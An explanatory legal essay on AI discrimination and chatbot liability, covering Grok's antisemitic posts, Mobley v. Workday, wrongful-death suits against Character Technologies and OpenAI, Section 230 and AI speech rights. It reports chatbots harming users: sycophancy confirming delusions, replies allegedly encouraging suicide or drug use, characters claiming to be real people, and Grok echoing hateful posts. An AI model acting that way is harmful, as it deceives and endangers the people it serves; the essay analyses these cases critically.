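Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new text told the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". But according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI's apology blamed an update to code outside the language model, which the company said had been active for 16 hours.

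According to xAI, that update mistakenly gave Grok old instructions. One described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Others told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes the company's explanation that an instruction to "follow the tone and context" made Grok echo offensive posts in a thread when it should have refused.

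This explanation is plausible, because a model's output depends on its instructions and the posts it is given. But it is the company's account of its own failure, and outsiders cannot tell how much the earlier public instruction contributed. Faulty instructions also do not entirely excuse the output. A post can be engaging without praising Hitler, and better training might have prevented the praise despite the instructions.

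The episode is good evidence that xAI could influence what Grok generated. Nobody at the company chose the word "MechaHitler", but a few lines of instructions apparently changed what the system generated for thousands of readers. xAI also had a way to limit the damage, which it could presumably have used before 8 July. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

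### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit over AI discrimination concerns Workday's hiring software, not a chatbot. Employers use the software to process and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was unsuccessful every time. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

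At the pleading stage of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin (2024) rejected Workday's argument that it was only a software vendor and not subject to employment law. She held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a function employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or software performs that function.

Lin gave the example of a vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know this, so they have no discriminatory intent, and if the vendor is exempt, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older applicants and from an email program that delivers a rejection, since neither of those takes part in the decision.

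The ruling allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. It did not establish that the software was biased. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to bring an age discrimination claim collectively, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, Lin let claims under California law continue. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that Workday could be directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers were liable.

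Workday denies the allegations. It told Reuters that its technology considers only qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360 reports that the plaintiffs cannot check those tests because the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results.

In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined the age claim. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence because it doesn't compare selection rates, and the outcomes were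 rejection or silence, which job seekers often get from any employer. The plaintiffs also have a serious problem, because the data they obtained from Workday do not include applicants' ages. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

The age claim could also fail for a purely legal reason. HR Dive reports that Workday argues the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, a position two federal appeals courts have accepted.

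### Between an opinion and a decision

The First Amendment protects a newspaper columnist's opinion that women make bad pilots, but an airline that rejects women because it agrees with her breaks the law. The Supreme Court explained the distinction in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) with the example of an employer's "White Applicants Only" sign. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force the employer to take the sign down, but the ban still regulates conduct.

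Grok's posts are at the speech end of this range. American law has no general exception for hate speech, so most of the posts would probably have been protected if a person had written them. That does not settle whether they are protected when software generates them.

The "no" in the résumé audit is generated language, but if a company's system automatically rejects every applicant who receives it, the word is also the hiring decision. In *Mobley*, Lin described screening as "conduct that is at the heart of equal access to employment opportunities". A company that added a paragraph of explanation to each "no" would still be rejecting applicants.

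The care summary is harder to classify because a person reads it before acting. A regulator could avoid judging individual sentences by holding the local authority responsible for unequal care and requiring it to test the tools it uses. This would work less well against the model's developer, which may not know anyone is using the model for care records. Lin's test raises a similar difficulty for hiring. If a manager pastes 50 résumés into a general chatbot and asks for the best five, the chatbot takes part in the decision more than a spreadsheet does. But its developer, unlike Workday, never agreed to screen applicants for that employer.

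Salary advice may fall outside employment law. The federal laws in *Mobley* apply to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, and a chatbot that advises a job seeker normally acts for none of them. The user also decides for herself what salary to request. Some states have adopted anti-discrimination rules for AI, over federal opposition, but rules about decisions such as hiring would not necessarily cover private advice. A woman who is advised to ask for $15,000 less than a man would be, and does so, may therefore lose money without having a clear legal claim.

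### The dispute over political bias

Many conservatives who call chatbots biased mean that they favour progressive views. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. His order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts the models' output. On this view, training a model to avoid stereotypes can itself make it biased.

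The résumé audit gives both sides some support. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White and male names, the problem civil rights groups have long described, while several later models favoured Black and female names, as critics of "woke" AI would expect. The audit can detect either bias because it compares how a model treats people, which does not require agreement about politics.

A political slant in a chatbot's answers is harder to measure. Two people may disagree about whether an answer on immigration is neutral, and neither has necessarily received worse service. Discrimination against users for their political views would be easier to test, because researchers could have a conservative and a progressive ask for the same help with a tax form and compare the answers. If one got a worse answer, that user would have received worse service, even though federal employment law does not generally protect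 political opinion.

Telling Grok not to fear offending people may have been an attempt to correct a political slant, but that instruction did not tell it to treat people equally. A model can become less "politically correct" and more hostile to Jews at the same time, so a developer that wants both to correct a slant and to ensure equal treatment needs to test for both.

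## Lawsuits over chatbot harm: product, speech or unfair practice

A woman who asks for too little pay because of a chatbot's advice may have no clear legal claim, but a family that blames a chatbot for a death has several, which its lawyers usually file together. Adam Raine's parents pleaded product liability, negligence and a breach of California's unfair competition law in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI.

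As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot maker liable for a death, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a case-by-case review of court dockets (Moen, 2026). On 1 December, KQED reported that families suing OpenAI in San Francisco did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

The companies' main defences are that generated text is not a product and that the First Amendment protects it. Plaintiffs try to avoid both defences by suing over the system's design rather than its words. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the most detailed ruling on that strategy, but the case settled before trial.

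### What a plaintiff has to prove

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Where it often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The defendant sold a product, its design was unreasonably dangerous, and the design caused the injury | Whether generated text is a product; cause |
| Failure to warn | The product had a risk the maker knew or should have known about, the maker gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the injury | Whether anyone would have acted on the warning |
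| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury | Duty, especially in cases of suicide or crime; cause |
| Consumer protection | The company engaged in a deceptive or unfair practice; a private plaintiff usually also has to prove a resulting loss | Whether a claim was specific enough to be false; the link between the claim and the loss |

Under strict product liability, a ladder manufacturer can be liable for a rung that snaps even if it took every reasonable care. Plaintiffs like this rule because they have to prove a defect but not carelessness. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury and the manufacturer cannot prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

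OpenAI could argue, for example, that memory saves millions of users from repeating themselves. The Raines could answer that the company could have protected their son without removing memory, by ending or redirecting conversations that, they allege, its software had repeatedly flagged. Later improvements may also help the Raines. In OpenAI's tests, its October 2025 model handled conversations about suicide better than the August version, which suggests that a safer design was feasible. California courts generally let jurors in strict liability cases hear about such changes, whereas federal courts usually don't allow them as proof of a defect.

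A failure-to-warn claim depends on whether a warning would have changed what someone did. A buyer who never read the label on a candle cannot easily argue that a better label would have prevented the fire. With a chatbot, the missing warning may belong in an answer instead of on a label. In May 2026, the parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him detailed drug advice without warning him about lethal combinations (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would not have identified which drugs were dangerous together.

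Negligence depends on the company's conduct, so evidence that it skipped safety tests or ignored warnings can be decisive. But the plaintiff must also show that the company owed a duty of care. Under Florida law, for instance, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Someone who creates a foreseeable risk can also owe a duty, and plaintiffs rely on that broader rule.

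Causation is a problem for all of these claims, because the plaintiff normally has to show that the chatbot more likely than not contributed to the injury. Suppose researchers found that heavy use raised the suicide rate from 9 to 12 per 100,000. Three of every 12 deaths among heavy users would then be due to the chatbot, so the chance that it caused any particular death would be 25%. A family with only that statistic would lose, because the rate would have to more than double, to above 18, before the chatbot became the more likely cause. American courts have often reasoned this way about drugs and chemicals.

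Families suing over chatbots have a written record of the exposure, which drug plaintiffs lack. A log of a chatbot encouraging a specific plan shortly before someone carries it out is evidence about that person rather than an average user. But it does not show what the person would have done without the encouragement.

Consumer protection law focuses on the company's statements about its product rather than the chatbot's replies. If a company tells parents that an app is safe for 12-year-olds despite having evidence that it is not, the false statement comes from the company's employees, and nobody has to decide who wrote the chatbot's sentences. State attorneys general can usually bring such a case without proving that the statement caused a particular death. However, the state may win penalties and a court order without any compensation for families.

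### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024, after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Garcia later agreed to drop Alphabet from the suit. The founders had developed language models at Google before they left to start Character Technologies, and Google later rehired them.

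In January 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. In a motion quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, the company argued that although its chatbots were "novel technology", "the principles requiring dismissal are long settled". Those principles came from decades of lawsuits that blamed films, games and music for deaths. In one, a federal appeals court rejected product claims over video games, films and websites that had allegedly influenced a school shooter. In another, a court refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books. The think tank AEI described the supporting cases as a "mountain" of precedent.

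In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), issued in May, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue but accepted part of the company's free speech argument. She assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as the procedure requires.

The company had argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. Garcia replied that the company could not assert its users' rights. Conway sided with the company on this point. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men who could not buy the beer. A successful lawsuit against Character Technologies would likewise restrict what its users could receive.

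But the company also had to show that the output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that it was. The defendants had compared the chatbot to characters in video games and to people on social media, which both involve protected expression. Courts protect games because they communicate ideas, and Conway wanted to know how the chatbot was similar. She thought the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to a language model.

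Conway left the company free to try again with evidence and did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman still called her position clearly wrong, because strings of words are speech by definition and the harder question is who the speaker is. He also pointed out that Barrett's opinion is a concurrence and so is not law. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called Conway's analysis "cursory" and explained that a defendant cannot automatically appeal right away when a federal court refuses to dismiss a case.

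Conway held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's product liability claims about defects in the app, but not for those about the ideas or expressions it conveyed. Courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, but they disagree about apps. She cited a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court in that case held that the app was a product because the claim concerned the app's defects and not any ideas in it.

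She listed missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, humanlike mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content. She wrote that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Most of the dispute about the ruling is over whether this connection between the design and his death is good enough.

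Her rulings on the other claims matter for later cases:

- **Duty.** Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell. Conway found a duty anyway, because the company had released a product that created a foreseeable risk and was able to control that risk.
- **Warning.** Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. That was enough, and she did not have to show that she usually read warnings. Goldman questioned whether the company would have shown a warning to her, since it was Sewell who used the app.
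- **Deception.** Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them. She never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters held licences, so Conway relied on the humanlike design. Goldman considers the characters' claims to be part of the fiction, not marketing.
- **Emotional distress.** Conway dismissed this claim. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, and the alleged conduct targeted Sewell, not his mother.
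- **Google.** Garcia alleged that Google knew from its own research that the underlying technology was dangerous and supplied computing power tailored to the start-up's needs. If true, that could make Google liable for aiding and abetting.

The last of these could affect the whole industry, because firms that supply models or computing power to start-ups usually have far more money than the start-ups do. Goldman warned that such liability might lead large companies to stop licensing their models. But Conway's reasoning depended on Google's unusually close relationship with Character Technologies, which she contrasted with services that anyone can use.

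Garcia's lawyers called the decision historic. In Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they described the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product. Conway's narrower holding concerned defects in the app.

The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia filed a final dismissal on 15 October, according to Moen. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so she cannot bring the same claims again. The settlement terms are not on the docket. Family suits in Texas, Colorado and New York ended the same month, after a California probate court in July approved a "global settlement" with numerous claimants.

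Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October (case 26-11603), according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company told the court that high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators had left it without enough cash. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) confirmed the filing and reported that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable bid.

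The lawsuits may not have caused the company's bankruptcy, because it also described its business as expensive to develop. But the bankruptcy is a warning to future plaintiffs that a court victory against a start-up may be worth little if the start-up has no money, which is another reason to sue its larger partners.

Conway's order does not bind any other judge, and no appeals court will now review it. It remains influential because it gives plaintiffs a way to write a complaint, with a missing safeguard as the defect and the conversation as its result.

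### The cases against OpenAI

In November 2025, lawyers for seven of the people and families suing OpenAI asked California's courts to coordinate their cases. They listed such defects as persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure to continue the conversation, and round-the-clock availability that could replace human relationships. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which combined 12 cases as "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431.

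OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams. The order paused every case and barred challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. That judge now manages shared evidence and legal questions across the cases, which had grown to 33 by December. Each plaintiff will still have to prove what happened to one particular person, because this is not a class action. OpenAI can also still argue that ChatGPT is not a product, since the proceeding's title does not decide that question.

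Plaintiffs continue to file suits based on different versions of the theory. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's death. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law expects the suits it filed in October, including one for the family of Mathias Habib, to join the San Francisco proceeding.

The two estates from the Connecticut killings sued in different courts. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court in December 2025, alleging that OpenAI had sold "a defective product that validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother", Fortune (2025) reports. The estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued in federal court, where Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the case to continue in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide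 tied to ChatGPT*. He ruled only on the federal case's overlap with the state case, not on whether ChatGPT was defective.

Adams's case may be easier than her son's in one respect. Courts have long hesitated to blame others for a suicide, but Adams did not choose to die or to use ChatGPT. Product liability law can also protect bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car whose brakes failed. Her estate must still show that the chatbot's replies contributed to Soelberg's decision to kill her.

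### Mass shootings and the duty to act

OpenAI's free speech defence is most directly relevant in the cases over the Florida State University shooting. Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that the widow of one victim sued in May 2026, two injured bystanders followed in July, and Reese Gourley, another survivor, sued in August. In October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

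The widow responded that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The word "conduct" is important because she can argue that the company's actions caused the harm if the case is about design and monitoring, whereas a case about answers to questions on guns and crowds looks much more like a lawsuit against a reference book's author.

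OpenAI has a stronger defence here than Character Technologies had. The answers were apparently accurate, and many people would have innocent reasons to ask the same questions. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that someone afraid of school shootings might ask what happens after one, and that withholding the information probably would not have prevented the attack. The causation argument may be harder for the plaintiffs to overcome than the First Amendment, because the gunman could probably have found out elsewhere when the building would be busy.

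Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have a different negligence claim. Michigan Public (2026) reports on seven suits in San Francisco's federal court over a school shooting in the town on 10 February 2026. The suits allege that OpenAI failed to tell the authorities about the shooter after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning". They also allege that ChatGPT was defective because it neither challenged her nor directed her to help.

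The claim about reporting avoids much of the speech problem, because the families could make it even if ChatGPT had never replied. It also counters OpenAI's argument in the Florida cases that it could not have known what a user planned. The difficulty is showing that OpenAI had a duty to report. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court required a psychotherapist to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. OpenAI can argue that it is not a therapist, and that its software flags many people who would never hurt anyone. The second argument would be much weaker if an employee had confirmed that a particular threat looked serious.

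### The state suits over safety claims

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 28 September he sought an emergency order to stop the company from developing new models (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October, each in its own state court. The courts hearing these nine suits could answer much the same questions differently.

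Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states accuse OpenAI of exaggerating its products' safety, citing the company's nonprofit origins, a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

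Some of these statements are much more useful than others as evidence of deception. A parent might well rely on an age rating, and a court can compare it with what the company knew about children's use. A pledge about computing power is specific enough to check, but few parents would choose a chatbot because of it. "Trustworthy and reliable" is vaguer, and companies can often defend such language as ordinary sales talk. The states' strongest claims will be those where an internal document contradicts a precise promise.

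The First Amendment is also a weaker defence to these claims, because it does not protect false or misleading advertising. The states' argument that sycophancy is evidence of manipulation is closer to the private lawsuits. Ordering OpenAI to correct an age rating would raise few free speech problems, but ordering it to change how ChatGPT discusses suicide, or to stop developing models altogether, would raise many more.

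### Can a defect exist apart from the words?

The leading case against treating information as a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate them and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They alleged that the book misidentified a deadly species. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. It held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The judges feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

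The same court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be a product. *Winter* therefore helps both sides, since OpenAI can compare ChatGPT to the mushroom book and plaintiffs can compare it to the compass.

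A suit that parents filed in California in October 2026 shows how hard this choice can be. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive. If she had copied the schedule from a book, *Winter* would probably protect the publisher, but a book cannot write a schedule for one patient. The parents argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, and doctors can be liable for bad advice even though it consists of words.

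Goldman argues that design can't be separated from content, because an app's design is part of its developer's expression and nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. But whether the two can be separated depends on which alleged defect is considered.

| Alleged defect | Can an engineer describe it without quoting a reply? | How it could contribute to an injury |
|---|---|---|
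| No age check | Yes | A child receives replies unsuitable for children |
| No limit on long sessions | Yes | The user loses sleep or reads more harmful replies |
| Memory between chats | Yes | Details from old chats shape new replies |
| Humanlike mannerisms | Partly, since typing dots are not words but "Uhm" is | The user comes to feel that a person is speaking |
| Sycophancy | Only by comparing replies with users' messages | Replies confirm a delusion or a dangerous plan |
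| Encouragement of suicide | No | A reply strengthens the user's intent |
| Answers about guns and crowds | No | A reply helps an attacker prepare |

Many of the defects can therefore exist whatever the chatbot writes, but the injuries usually depend on its particular words. An app without an age check would not have hurt Sewell if it had generated only recipes. Lost sleep is the clearest exception, since a person can stay up using a chatbot regardless of what it writes, just as with a slot machine.

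This is a weakness in Conway's reasoning. It is not enough that a design made a conversation possible, because a printing press also made the mushroom readers' injuries possible. But Goldman's argument would exempt too much. A car's satellite navigation system conveys information, yet a court should not have to excuse one that regularly directs drivers the wrong way along motorways just because its mistakes appear as words.

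A more useful test would be whether the company could fix the defect without deciding which ideas its users may read. Adding an age check or a session limit would pass. Sycophancy is a harder case because developers can detect it only by reading replies, but it is a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, not a view about any subject. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o without forbidding any opinions. A rule against answering questions about guns would fail the test, and so would a rule against discussing pessimistic philosophy, which ChatGPT allegedly discussed with Mathias Habib.

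The Constitution may still limit liability for a defect that passes this test. Goldman wrote in May 2025 that the government could not require websites to check users' ages, so an app could not be defective for lacking age checks. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors. That decision weakens his argument as it applies to apps that offer sexual role-play, but it does not establish that a general chatbot must check every user's age.

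### Section 230 and text the system wrote

Section 230 was not one of the main defences in *Garcia*, although it has ended many lawsuits against social media companies. It protects an online service only from liability for information that "another information content provider" supplied. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If Character Technologies was even partly responsible for creating a chatbot's reply, it seems to count as a provider of that reply, and the immunity would not apply.

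A company could argue that Section 230 protects it because its chatbot's words came from other people. The model learned from their writing and responded to a user's prompt. That argument reads the statute very broadly. Novelists also learn from other people's books, and journalists answer readers' questions, but they still write their own words. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might go beyond what Section 230 protects, but the Court decided the case without interpreting the statute.

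The immunity is more likely to apply where a user wrote some of the text. Users of Character.AI could write a character's name and description, and the company said that Sewell had rewritten some replies. It would be strange to treat the company as the author of sentences he typed himself. But Garcia alleged that characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data, so evidence of who wrote which words would have mattered. A similar question arises when an AI search answer quotes a web page exactly in one sentence and summarises it wrongly in the next.

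Some design claims fall outside Section 230 no matter who wrote the text. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. An appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim because the parents were suing over Snap's own design, not anything another user had posted. A claim about missing age checks is similar, although the danger in *Garcia* came largely from conversations rather than, as in *Lemmon*, from an incentive to drive fast.

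Companies may also find it awkward to use Section 230 and the First Amendment together. A company claiming a speaker's right would have to say that the output is its own expression, but Section 230 immunity would require it to say that somebody else provided the information. Lawyers can plead inconsistent defences, and Goldman notes that the *Garcia* defendants avoided much of the conflict by relying on their users' right to receive the output, which let them defend the chatbot's words without saying whose they were.

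## Is chatbot output protected speech, and whose?

Courts will find it hard to avoid asking whose speech a chatbot's output would be, because a right needs a holder, and different holders would object to different laws. The holder could be the machine, the company or the user, who could count as an author, a listener or both. A company might challenge a rule about how it trains its model, while a user might challenge a rule that stops the model from answering her. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* notes that courts have not yet given definitive guidance.

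### The machine

In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton asked whether an advanced AI could have speech rights of its own. Their article, *Siri-ously?*, starts from the reasons for protecting speech. Speech helps people find the truth, govern themselves and take part in a shared culture, and a capable AI could supply ideas for all three. Courts also protect speech by corporations, which are not human. Massaro and Norton concluded that legal doctrine presents "surprisingly few barriers" to protecting AI speakers.

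In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib replies that the value of AI speech is not enough to protect it, because the speaker must also be someone the Constitution protects. Speech by Belgians is valuable for the same reasons, yet foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, which is why the Belgian Ernest Mandel had none to assert. Corporations qualify, on Salib's reading of *Citizens United* (2010), only because they are associations of people with rights of their own.

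According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*, Garcia's lawyers argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a human's intent to communicate. They cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which the owners of Blackie, a cat they said could talk, challenged a requirement to buy a business licence for his performances. The judges, on the only federal appeals court to have considered whether an animal has First Amendment rights, wrote in a footnote that Blackie "cannot be considered a 'person'" and so had no protection under the Bill of Rights. They also saw no need for his owners to assert his rights, because "Blackie can clearly speak for himself." A joking footnote is weak authority, but other courts have also refused to extend the ban on slavery to orcas or the right to challenge unlawful detention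 to an elephant.

These rulings do not settle whether the law ought to change. The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out an argument against AI rights by John Basl and Joseph Bowen, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Only something with well-being, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, can have rights.
2. Nothing has well-being unless it has conscious experience.
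3. AI systems have no conscious experience.
4. AI systems therefore cannot have rights.

As Brown words it, the first step makes well-being sufficient for rights but not necessary, and the conclusion follows only if it is necessary. Even with that change, critics can attack two of the steps. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, so we might grant them rights just in case. Christian List points out that we give some rights to things without well-being, such as corporations, to protect people who have it.

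Brown replies that a right to speak requires more of its holder than rights in general do. People can reflect on what they have said and endorse it or take it back, and we have reason to doubt that a model can. The legal scholar Garvey objects that much human speech comes from unconscious emotion, but Brown answers that people have the capacity to reflect even when they do not use it. A chatbot can generate a retraction, but a sycophantic chatbot may retract a correct answer because the user is annoyed, which looks more like agreement than reflection. Brown also cites Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that a model cannot make assertions at all, because losing credibility is no worse for it than for a faulty thermometer.

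A judge who still wanted to recognise an AI speaker would have to decide which entity was speaking. Salib asks, for example, whether one copy of a model could bring a lawsuit that another copy had already lost. The AI might also be liable for its own libels, much as Air Canada wanted its chatbot to be responsible for its own statements, but a model has no money to pay damages. List suggests an AI right that protects other people's interests, which is more practical, but it is easier to examine as a right that those people hold.

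### The company

The company's claim relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which trade groups challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited large social media platforms' ability to moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but a majority explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order.

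In *AI + 1A*, a paper for TechFreedom, Corbin Barthold (2026) applies this reasoning to chatbots. An AI company selects the training data, decides which answers to reward and limits what the model generates. Barthold argues that these are editorial choices, so a law that dictates the output overrides the company's own expression. One example is Google's Gemini, whose image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google for the pictures, and Google changed the system.

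Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made a similar argument in *Garcia*. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) explains that a company could tell the people who rate its model's answers to reward criticism of abortion. It also describes how Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions because, the groups say, programmers had instructed it to emphasise that message.

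Most output has no such instruction behind it. Salib contrasts chatbots with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player is a border guard in a totalitarian state. Its designer had something to say about totalitarianism and made the scenes to convey it. OpenAI designed GPT-4 to write about almost anything, including subjects on which probably nobody at the company had anything to say, such as the mating habits of the western corn rootworm. Salib thinks training a model to behave well does not change this. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother has not said that she loves Jennifer, and she may not even like her.

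Atkinson and colleagues also argue that speech requires intent. A black armband worn to protest a war is speech, but scraps of black cloth in a garment factory are not, because nobody means anything by them. The law professor Dan Burk compares AI output to patterns in clouds and the sound of a seashell, in which people find a meaning that nobody put there.

Defenders of protection have two replies. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, point out that developers design models to generate text people can understand, and train them to favour some kinds of text over others, which nobody does with clouds. Barthold argues that a speaker need not foresee every detail. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would fall, and no librarian knows every opinion in the library. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court let the organisers of a Boston parade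 exclude a gay group even though they had admitted almost everyone else. It also held that protected expression does not need a narrow, clearly stated message, and gave Pollock's paintings as an example.

*Hurley* is a good answer to Salib's demand for a particular message, but not to the objection about foresight. Pollock could look at a painting before he exhibited it, every book in the library had an author, and the groups in the parade had their own messages. But no person wrote or chose ChatGPT's false claim about Mark Walters, and the user was the first to see it.

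Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*. She agreed that platforms can express themselves through algorithms that carry out their owners' decisions. But if the owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts those are, she asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice"? She did not answer, though Barthold complains that the *Garcia* court and two others have since treated her question as a conclusion. AEI objects that she was discussing algorithms that handle other people's posts, not text generated by a chatbot. That is true, but *Moody* as a whole was about other people's posts, so the objection also weakens the company's best precedent.

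The company's claim is strong for the choices its employees make and weak for the individual sentences its chatbot generates. Both sides accept part of this. Volokh and colleagues warn that their argument may reach too far, since companies also influence their speech by hiring and firing people, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of those decisions. Atkinson and colleagues concede that output may be speech when a developer directs the model to produce it. An instruction to mention "white genocide" would then be the company's expression, but a fact the chatbot states about rootworms would not.

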